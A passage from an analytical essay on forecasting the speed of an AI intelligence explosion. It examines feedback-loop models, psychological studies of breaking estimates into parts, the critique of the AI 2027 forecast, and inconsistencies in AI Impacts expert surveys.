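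Slow processes affect the model in another way. The one-line formula lets every improvement feed back at once, whereas a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore models the loop as a series of separate rounds, and calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth then cannot become infinite by any date, however much each round achieves, though it can still outrun every exponential curve. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. His r passes 1 at the same point as λ/β does, but the two differ elsewhere.)

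Ord's result explains why the halving mattered in the illustration of Good's loop where each redesign takes half as long as the one before. If rounds shrink that way, even a fixed gain in each would carry the total past every limit within two years, which no gain per round could do if the rounds stayed the same length. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the length of a round arbitrarily close to zero, as repeated halving would.

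A tenfold speed-up does not need infinite growth, so it is compatible with Ord's argument. But slow processes would constrain Chan and colleagues' proposed schedule quite early. In that schedule, software doubles in 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, so from the third doubling onwards, each takes less time than a three-month training run. At ten times today's pace, software would double more than six times during one such run. Most of the gains would have to come from shorter runs, or from improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

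### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

All this concerns what would happen if AI did most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return on research effort, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI capability.

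They set the return on research at about 1, because software and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

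Cunningham and colleagues check whether the condition is met by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since said that a more recent model makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. To meet the condition, those 16 points would have had to raise research effort nearly twelvefold.

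They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, and they call the calculation rough. It is also sensitive to the speed of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year (the highest estimate they list) and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would pass it. A critic who finds the conclusion reassuring therefore has reason to check the growth rate it assumes.

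### What a critic can dispute

Each belief that could have been behind the panel's "overall skepticism" now corresponds to a number. Someone who thinks machines are a long way from doing AI research can challenge the trend in task length, or the claim that each doubling of task length automates 60 per cent of what remains. Someone who thinks each gain will be harder than the last can argue that r is below 1 and cite computer chess. Someone who expects machines to improve themselves slowly enough for everyone to adapt can accept an r of 1.2 with software tripling yearly, which gives nearly five years before progress is ten times as fast.

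Giving the number also shows how much an objection would change the forecast. Lowering Chan and colleagues' λ from 1.40 to 0.5 while leaving r unchanged delays their tenfold speed-up by more than two years but does not prevent it. Setting r to 0.9 removes the sustained acceleration, though not the initial jump in the workforce. People who expect sustained acceleration should also give a value for r and a reason to expect it to stay above 1 once the supply of computers stops growing.

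If one side then says 1.4 and the other 0.9, both know what evidence would change their estimates. They would need to know how fast software efficiency is improving inside the leading laboratories, and how those laboratories divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put these figures at the top of their list of unknowns and ask the companies to publish them.

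## Whether breaking a question into parts makes forecasts more accurate

Putting a number on r shows two people where they disagree, but both could still be wrong. In 2009 Yudkowsky was willing to consider modular analyses but not overall impressions. An outsider choosing between the two needs to know whether people who split up a question tend to give more accurate answers. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with questions that have known answers. They found that splitting makes answers much more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

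### Estimating unknown quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students up to five questions each, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts of the answer, which were then combined by simple arithmetic. For the film question, the parts included the population, average family size, the share of families with a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each owner used. Two of the researchers and a colleague had written the breakdowns without knowing the true figures, so they could not have chosen the parts to fit the right answers.

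Armstrong and his co-authors scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. Students who estimated the parts did significantly better in nine of thirteen comparisons and worse in only one, where they scored 6.0 against 5.9 for direct estimates. Estimating the parts helped most on the questions students knew least about. For the number of American families, the median score was about 1.3 with either method. For tobacco production, 64 per cent of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the answers built from parts.

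The hardest question concerned a contest in which Philadelphia's high schools sent a radio station 66.5 million handwritten postcards to win a rock concert. In one group, estimating the parts reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large for the answer to be useful for most purposes.

Armstrong later found that splitting a question into parts helps in fewer cases than he had thought. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that it helps mainly with very large, uncertain numbers, for which people have little feel. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without question. Dividing it by Philadelphia's population would have exposed the mistake, because the result is more than ten thousand postcards per person.

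They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, again directly or in parts. The table gives the average error for each, on the same scale as before.

| Quantity | True value | Error when asked directly | Error when asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
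| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
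| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question into parts reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers are small enough to be chance. The median improvement is about fourfold when one error is divided by the other for each quantity. MacGregor and Armstrong exaggerate it as roughly twentyfold because they subtracted one error from the other and took the median difference, which is 19.78.

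For the small quantities, splitting the question mostly made estimates less accurate. People asked directly about Argentine immigrants were wrong by a factor of five, but those who estimated the parts were wrong by a factor of 47. They found the parts as hard to estimate as the whole, and multiplying several uncertain numbers can compound their errors. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, the answer is 44 per cent too high, and if six parts are each 50 per cent too high, the answer is about eleven times the true value.

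MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question into parts works when the whole is very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. Takeoff speed easily meets the first condition, but only some of its parts meet the second. A company can measure how fast its software is improving, but nobody can yet measure how r will behave once computing power stops growing.

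Errors in a takeoff forecast can also push the result in the same direction. In the feedback model, the growth rate of software affects the forecast twice, because it sets the initial speed and is used to estimate r. Suppose λ is 1, research labour grows at a rate of 0.9 a year and software grows at 1.1. Then r is 1.22, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 4.5 years. A forecaster who overestimates software growth by 30 per cent gets an r of 1.59 and a wait of only 1.7 years.

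### Estimating probabilities

An outsider also wants a forecaster to be well calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their answers were to be within 10 per cent of the truth. People who answered directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to be that close, but only 11 per cent were. Those who estimated parts expected 33 per cent, but only 9 per cent were. Splitting the question made people slightly less overconfident but did not produce more answers that were nearly right.

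Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, tested calibration more thoroughly. They asked people for a range of possible values for quantities from an almanac, including a value that the truth had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Some people judged the quantity directly, some judged parts that the experimenters had chosen, and others chose their own parts. Neither form of splitting significantly affected accuracy or calibration. People who judged directly tended to guess too low and were often surprised by high values, and those who used parts tended to make the opposite errors.

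Henrion's results partly conflict with the earlier ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report that Henrion's participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, and that the experimenters told them the US population, a figure that had caused trouble in Oregon. These conditions favour splitting a question into parts, so the lack of a benefit is evidence against any general rule that splitting helps.

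Results for yes-or-no events also conflict. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events, including combinations of events that they judged both as a whole and through the probabilities of the parts. Forecasts that the researchers assembled from the parts were no better calibrated than the overall ones. Two experiments in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* found that breaking questions into parts helped. Business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately, and more consistently when asked again, if they gave probabilities conditional on a related event and a formula combined them. This is apparently because combining several answers averages out some of the random error in each. Asking the same person twice, or asking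 several people, might give some of the same benefit without breaking the question into parts.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a short online review, quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research which found that few studies had compared forecasts made in parts with a control group. Some of the successes involved data such as sales figures, where forecasters estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events that have never happened.

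A commenter on the review adds that splitting a question makes people think about it for longer, so effort may explain some of the benefit. Armstrong's 1975 experiment roughly tests this, because the researchers told one group to use the full fifteen minutes whether or not their questions were split. Splitting still helped that group on four of the five questions, but mostly by less than it helped the group that could stop early. The researchers also changed the wording, question order and prizes between the groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

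### Causes missing from the list

When a question is broken into parts, people tend to overlook whatever is left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches for specific causes, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the six specific branches missing. Everyone estimated how many failures out of a hundred belonged to each branch on their diagram.

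*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for one shortened version of the diagram. People shown the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other" and 39 per cent under the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Without those branches, the share for "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent. It only doubled, and people spread the remaining thirty or so percentage points over the causes still shown. Professional mechanics with about fifteen years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people shown the shortened diagram also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

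The main reason seems to be that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) separated this from other explanations in an experiment and found it to be a broad threat to such estimates.

Someone who works through Chan and colleagues' frictions one by one faces a similar problem. The list includes diminishing returns and slow training runs but not a government order to stop, so the reader may give such an order too little weight or none. A sceptic's list of obstacles can mislead in the opposite direction if it leaves out ways around them.

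### Possibilities that grow when someone lists them

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how it is described. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities usually makes the event seem more likely. For example, "death in an accident" seems less likely than "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", although both describe the same event.

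Experts can assign more probability to a category when it is split into parts, even in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave the last 50 per cent. The other half got a list that also named three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the first list had left under "none of the above". On average, they gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, and they gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

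The researchers also described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living longer. These outcomes cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164. Each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the answers added up to 99 per cent. The physicians' error therefore arose from comparing one named outcome with several unnamed ones.

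Breaking a question into parts can change a forecast even when the evidence hasn't changed. Someone might put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10 per cent, but say 7, 5 and 4 per cent when asked separately about explosions driven by better software, AI-designed chips and automated factories, which adds up to 16. A sceptic can lower the estimate by listing ways an explosion could fizzle out. Both would have a detailed breakdown to show, and each would probably find their own persuasive.

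This inconsistency doesn't show which version is more accurate. A general question can make people forget real possibilities, and a detailed one can make them exaggerate the possibilities it mentions. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, for example, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many telephone calls they had made at work. People already overreported when asked a single question, and splitting it by place or time made them overreport more.

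### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Breaking a question into parts can also push a probability down. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many steps that must all happen, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a very small number. His best-known example is an August 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

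One of the three habits Yudkowsky blames is that people avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent, even for steps that are nearly certain. If ten steps each have a probability of 95 per cent, the probability of all ten happening is about 60 per cent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80 per cent will arrive at about 11 per cent.

People also forget to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone in 2015 might have given Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving the last stage, but a candidate who has survived the five before it is clearly stronger than he looked at the start. The third habit is to overlook other routes to the same result, so that failing at one step seems to rule it out.

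Like the Kelvin example, Silver's forecast is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky already knew the outcome. The same method would have given a 2 per cent chance to many candidates who did lose. There is also contrary evidence. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) points out that people often overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. If two independent events each have a probability of 50 per cent, the probability of both is 25 per cent, so someone who guesses 35 per cent would be more accurate if they multiplied the two probabilities.

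A low probability from a long chain of steps doesn't prove that the forecaster committed the fallacy, so a reader has to look at the steps. One premise in Chalmers's argument is that if AI beyond human level exists, AI far beyond human level will soon follow. A critic who gives this premise 50 per cent because building AI beyond human level at all looks hard has counted that difficulty twice.

### When to trust an unexplained intuition

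If splitting a question is so unreliable, an experienced person's unexplained judgement may sometimes be the better guide. In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who had reached opposite views of intuition, wrote a joint paper on when to trust it. Klein had studied fire commanders who pull their crews out of a building before they can say what is wrong. Kahneman had studied confident judgements that turn out badly, including his own early assessments of officer candidates for the Israeli army.

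Kahneman and Klein agreed that expert intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that what an expert can observe has a stable connection with what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters largely meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where players never know the next card but the odds stay the same and they play thousands of hands. Confidence does not make up for the lack of either condition, because people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

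Takeoff speed fails both tests. There has never been a takeoff, so no researcher can have learned which signs come before a fast one. Someone who made a forecast in 2009 would wait decades for feedback and get it only once. By this standard, the AAAI panel's overall impression and an enthusiast's feeling that an explosion is close both deserve little trust as intuitions, however eminent the panel's members are.

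But some parts of the question come closer to meeting the conditions. AI researchers often see within days or weeks whether an idea has improved a model. Over a career, they may learn to judge how much harder the next improvement will be, or how often a trick that works on a small model also works on a large one. Kahneman and Klein noticed that professionals can have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and may not know which are which. This supports part of Hanson's case for listening to leading researchers, but it suggests asking them about diminishing returns and experiments instead of takeoff as a whole.

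The intuitions will also go out of date if the environment changes. A researcher who learned how long projects take by working with human colleagues has little experience of laboratories where AI does most of the work.

### Hanson's demand that ideas work elsewhere first

Explicit models of takeoff also lack feedback, as Hanson complained in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts and mechanisms, and that people should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI relied on concepts that had not passed such a test, whereas economists had tried theirs on many kinds of growth.

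It is fair to demand that an idea be tested successfully on many similar cases, but the standard is severe. Hanson's own forecasts relied partly on past jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, such as those that came with farming and industry, and there have been only a few. Applied consistently, the standard would leave very little basis for any claim about an unprecedented event, including the claim that it is unlikely.

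The feedback model partly meets the demand, since economists had already used its formula to study human research. But there is no earlier case against which to test the step that produces an explosion, in which better software does the research that improves it further. Readers can therefore put some trust in the claim that ideas get harder to find, but much less in a date for a tenfold speed-up.

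### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group also published several appendices of forecasts and the code for its simulations. Its members argued that 2027 was plausible, though none of them thought it was the middle of the range of likely dates.

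A computational physicist who blogs under the name titotal examined the forecast of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does an AI researcher's coding work about thirty times as fast and as cheaply. The forecast is about when a takeoff could start, not how fast it would go, but the dispute over it shows what can be wrong with a detailed breakdown of either question.

One of the group's two methods starts from the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, which the group put at 15 minutes, and projects it forward until it reaches a threshold for a superhuman coder. One forecaster set that threshold at a month and a half of human work, while Eli Lifland, another member, set it at ten years. Each gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to every doubling taking equally long, and roughly 40 per cent to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time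 than the one before.

The choice of curve greatly affects the predicted wait for a superhuman coder. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and a working year has 2,000 hours. Without the model's other adjustments, the wait would be as follows.

| Curve | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes five months | 50 months | 81 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | 33 months | 41 months |

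On the second curve, even an infinite number of doublings takes only fifty months, so almost any threshold gives a date within a few years. The starting point hardly matters either. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks today instead of 15-minute ones, reaching the ten-year threshold would take four months longer. The date depends mostly on the assumed 10 per cent, though a reader who sees forecasters carefully estimating today's abilities and the required threshold may think those estimates settle it.

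Titotal argued that the group had barely justified this curve or tested it against data. Several curves fitted past progress about equally well, yet one reached infinity by 2030 while another reached tasks lasting only a few months. He also objected that the simulations always started from exactly 15 minutes, though the measurement had a wide margin of error, and that the published description did not always match the code.

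Another critic, who had run the code, said the model sped up progress a second time to account for AI's help with research. He thought these two accelerations almost entirely determined the main result, and that the authors should have published tests showing this.

Lifland had checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some points and promised to change the model's description. In replies to critics, he defended the model against the other points. He argued that dates for advanced AI matter and that nobody can estimate them without some intuitive guesses, so publishing the guesses in a model is better than giving a vague opinion. He said more testing would have taken much longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions. He regarded the two accelerations as separate effects, each supported by some evidence. He also denied that the model assumed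 an explosion, since many of its simulations did not produce one and anyone could enter other numbers.

Lifland is right that publishing is better than keeping quiet. Titotal could identify the curve and measure its effect only because the group had released its code, and no critic could do that with the panel's "overall skepticism". Openness to criticism is a reason to prefer models, but it doesn't make their dates more accurate than a guess, and here the dates came largely from a guess about the shape of a curve. Lifland's claim that more tests would not have changed the conclusions is hard to accept without the tests, because the choice of curve changes the answer by years.

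The group published a revised model in December 2025. One reader tried a similar experiment on it, removing the assumption that successive doublings get easier, and the predicted arrival of an automated coder moved to 2042.

### Telling a useful breakdown from a decorative one

A reader without time to rerun a forecast's code can still check a few things, the most informative being how the answer changes when the inputs do. Tadepalli reports which input causes most of the uncertainty about an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu published two versions of their analysis that point in opposite directions, so readers of either can see what the conclusion depends on. If a forecast barely moves when the numbers it discusses at length are changed, some other assumption is producing the result, and the reader should look for it.

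The parts should also be easier to judge than the whole. Records of chess programs' performance and of the length of tasks AI can complete give evidence about some parts of the takeoff question, and people can improve these records. But the number of extra researchers a more capable model is worth is about as hard to estimate as takeoff itself, so making it a separate variable adds little.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest testing this by asking a group of people for both the whole and the parts and comparing how widely the answers vary. If people agree more about the whole, the direct answer is better. A survey could do the same for takeoff by asking a random half of the researchers how long a tenfold speed-up would take, and the other half for the growth rate, λ and r.

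A careful forecaster also leaves room for causes that nobody has listed, and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. It helps to make the forecast twice, once from a list of routes to an intelligence explosion and once from a list of obstacles. If the probability of an explosion from the first list and the probability of no explosion from the second add up to much more than 100 per cent, the lists are affecting the answer.

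It also helps to know what the forecasters believed before they broke the question into parts. Someone who expected a fast takeoff, built a model and then lowered their estimate has learned something from the parts. If the estimate stayed the same, the model may still be sound, but the forecaster may also have made a snap judgement and filled in the reasoning afterwards.

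## Checking whether experts' survey answers agree with one another

When experts give their conclusions without their reasoning but have answered several related questions, readers can check whether the answers are consistent, even without knowing the truth. Someone who has worked out how long something will take should give consistent answers whether asked for a year or a probability. If the answers change a great deal with the wording of the question, the experts probably had no settled view.

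Two answers conflict only if nobody could reasonably hold both. An expert can consistently give an event a 20 per cent chance of happening within two years and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Giving it a 30 per cent chance within two years and 20 per cent within thirty is inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Many answers that look contradictory are about slightly different events.

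### The survey of October 2023

The best material for this check comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report its October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

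Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. In October 2025, she wrote in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that the 2024 results were still to come. She also explains there that her team randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. If two large random groups give very different answers, the difference almost certainly comes from the question rather than the people. The team also tested questions on volunteers who talked through their thinking as they answered, so careless drafting probably doesn't explain the conflicts that remain.

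### Three questions about takeoff

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording and results of its questions about takeoff. Most of them refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the researchers define as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent answered one of three questions about what would follow HLMI.

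| What respondents judged | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is "broadly correct" that, if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years | 299 | "About even chance" (41–60%) |
| The chance that, once HLMI exists, global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
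| The chance that, once HLMI exists, machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

An even chance of a tenfold speed-up within five years is consistent with a 20 per cent chance within two years and an 80 per cent chance within thirty, because any five-year probability between 20 and 80 per cent would fit. If the probability rises steadily from year two to year thirty, it is about 26 per cent at year five. If it rises by the same amount each time the number of years doubles, so that more of the rise comes early, it is about 40 per cent. The median for the five-year argument is roughly 43 per cent, near the bottom of its band, because 47 per cent of respondents chose a lower band.

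The wording could account for the small remaining difference. Respondents judged an argument that feedback *could* cause a tenfold speed-up, and someone can accept that argument while doubting that the speed-up will happen. The five years also start when AI does nearly all research, which might happen before machines can do every task. In that case, much of the speed-up might come before HLMI, leaving less to expect afterwards.

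The answers about faster technology and vastly better machines are also consistent with each other. Machines vastly better than people at every profession would be vastly better at research, so they would probably speed up technological progress. Progress could also speed up without them, for instance if companies ran millions of AI researchers of ordinary ability. A dramatic speed-up should therefore be at least as likely as vastly better machines, and the medians are higher for the speed-up in both periods.

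The 10 per cent answer is harder to explain given that the question counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". If software became three times as efficient every year, a system that was only slightly cheaper than human workers when HLMI arrived would cost about a ninth as much to run two years later. Someone who expects this and thinks a ninth is "vastly cheaper" should give a probability much higher than 10 per cent. Physical work partly justifies a lower answer, since robots may not fall in price so quickly. But respondents may also have pictured a superhuman mind and paid little attention to cost.

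Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial credence. That is fair, though the median answer of "about even chance" gives the conclusion little support. The five bands, from most likely to least, drew 9, 20, 24, 24 and 23 per cent of the answers. If everyone had ticked a band at random, each would have drawn about 20 per cent and the median would still have been "about even chance". The sampling error is about six percentage points, so another random group of the same size could easily have had a median of "unlikely".

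The full spread is more informative than the median, but people can summarise it selectively. An enthusiast can truthfully report that 53 per cent of researchers gave the argument at least an even chance, and a sceptic that 71 per cent gave it an even chance or less. AI Impacts' own page is the better source for the spread, because a chart in the journal article has the percentage labels in reverse order, with "quite likely" next to 0–20 per cent.

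The medians were also the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years rose from 50 per cent in 2016 to 60 per cent in the later surveys. This shows that the results do not depend on which researchers happened to reply in a given year. The researchers may still not have thought the matter through, since people with no settled view may react to the same words in the same way each time.

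### How medians can mislead

Even when every respondent is consistent, the medians may look inconsistent. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, by having them divide 100 per cent between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians are 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, which add up to only 75. Medians need not add up to 100 even when each person's answers do. The means, which are 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 per cent, do add up to 100.

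If every expert surveyed thinks one event is at least as likely as another, the median probability for that event will be at least as high. Readers can therefore compare medians when one event includes another, but they should not add them.

Another mistake is to read a median probability as a share of respondents. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of AI researchers and other experts. They asked how likely it was that machines would "greatly surpass" every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The median answer was 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. Some readers have taken the first figure to mean that only 10 per cent of the experts thought a takeoff that fast was possible.

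A median of 10 per cent means that at least half the respondents gave 10 per cent or less and at least half gave 10 per cent or more. Out of a hundred experts, fifty-one could have said 10 per cent and the other forty-nine 90 per cent, or nobody could have gone above 10 per cent. The median therefore doesn't show whether experts agree that the event is unlikely or are almost evenly split, and even those who answered 10 per cent thought the event possible.

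AI Impacts' medians for vastly better machines, 10 and 60 per cent, are close to Müller and Bostrom's, but the two surveys used different starting points and endpoints. Müller and Bostrom counted from when machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and AI Impacts from when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Müller and Bostrom's endpoint was machines that "greatly surpass" people in most professions, while AI Impacts required machines to be vastly better in all of them. "Greatly surpass" is also vague. A respondent who thought it included doing human work at twice the speed could expect it within two years simply because computers keep improving. So the similar numbers are only weak evidence that the two groups held the same view.

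### Every task or every job

The largest conflict in the 2023 survey is over when machines will reach human level. One random group estimated when HLMI would be feasible, and another estimated the same for full automation of labour (FAOL). FAOL means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concern what is possible rather than what employers adopt.

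An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But when the researchers averaged each group's probability curves, FAOL came later than HLMI.

| | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
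| FAOL (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap of 69 years somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the FAOL curve rises so slowly that a small difference in probability shifts the date by many years. Comparing probabilities for a single year avoids this problem. For 2047, the HLMI group gave 50 per cent, while a straight line between the FAOL group's two dates gives about 15 per cent. The true curve may not be straight, but the disagreement is still large. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

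Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that respondents answered differently because of how the question presented its subject. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, and point to two other differences between the questions.

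Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents in the FAOL group may have allowed for war or some other catastrophe. But the FAOL group's date for a 10 per cent chance was already ten years later than the HLMI group's, and it was only fourteen years after the survey. Disruption could explain much of that gap only if respondents thought it very likely and very soon.

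Before judging all occupations together, the FAOL group also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. They therefore had a hard case in mind, often one close to their own work, when they made their overall estimate. The HLMI group had no such reminder. This fits the earlier evidence that naming specific possibilities changes how likely people think an event is.

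Asking about occupations may by itself also lead experts to give later dates. The 50 per cent dates for surgeons and AI researchers both come after the one for HLMI, although machines that do every task better than people must also do surgery and AI research better. The delay therefore doesn't come only from some last job that nobody can imagine a machine doing. The later date for AI researchers also matters for takeoff, because the feedback loop needs machines that can do AI research. A forecaster who starts the loop at the HLMI date will predict an earlier takeoff than one who starts it at the date for AI researchers, even though both use the same survey.

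The FAOL group looked at several occupations before judging the whole, which might be a reason to prefer its answer. But more detail doesn't always make an answer more accurate, and the FAOL date was also less stable, moving 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once. Grace and colleagues also ran a much cleaner test that kept the definition of HLMI the same and changed only which numbers respondents had to supply. Half the HLMI group gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

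The people who gave years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. A difference in meaning can't explain the gap, because "a 50 per cent chance within 17 years" and "17 years until a 50 per cent chance" are the same statement. The researchers found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The published date of 2047 combines the answers from both halves, so it depends partly on how many people received each version. If everyone had given probabilities, the date would have been ten years later. The narrow margin of error around the published curve covers only the chance involved in who replied, so it does not reflect this difference.

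Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 per cent date for HLMI moved about 12 years earlier among people who answered in years, in an analysis that gave extreme answers less weight. Even the wording that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. So something had changed AI researchers' minds, whichever wording gives the better date.

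Grace and colleagues estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had come towards human level in that time. If a respondent said their area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would reach human level in another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL when respondents answered directly.

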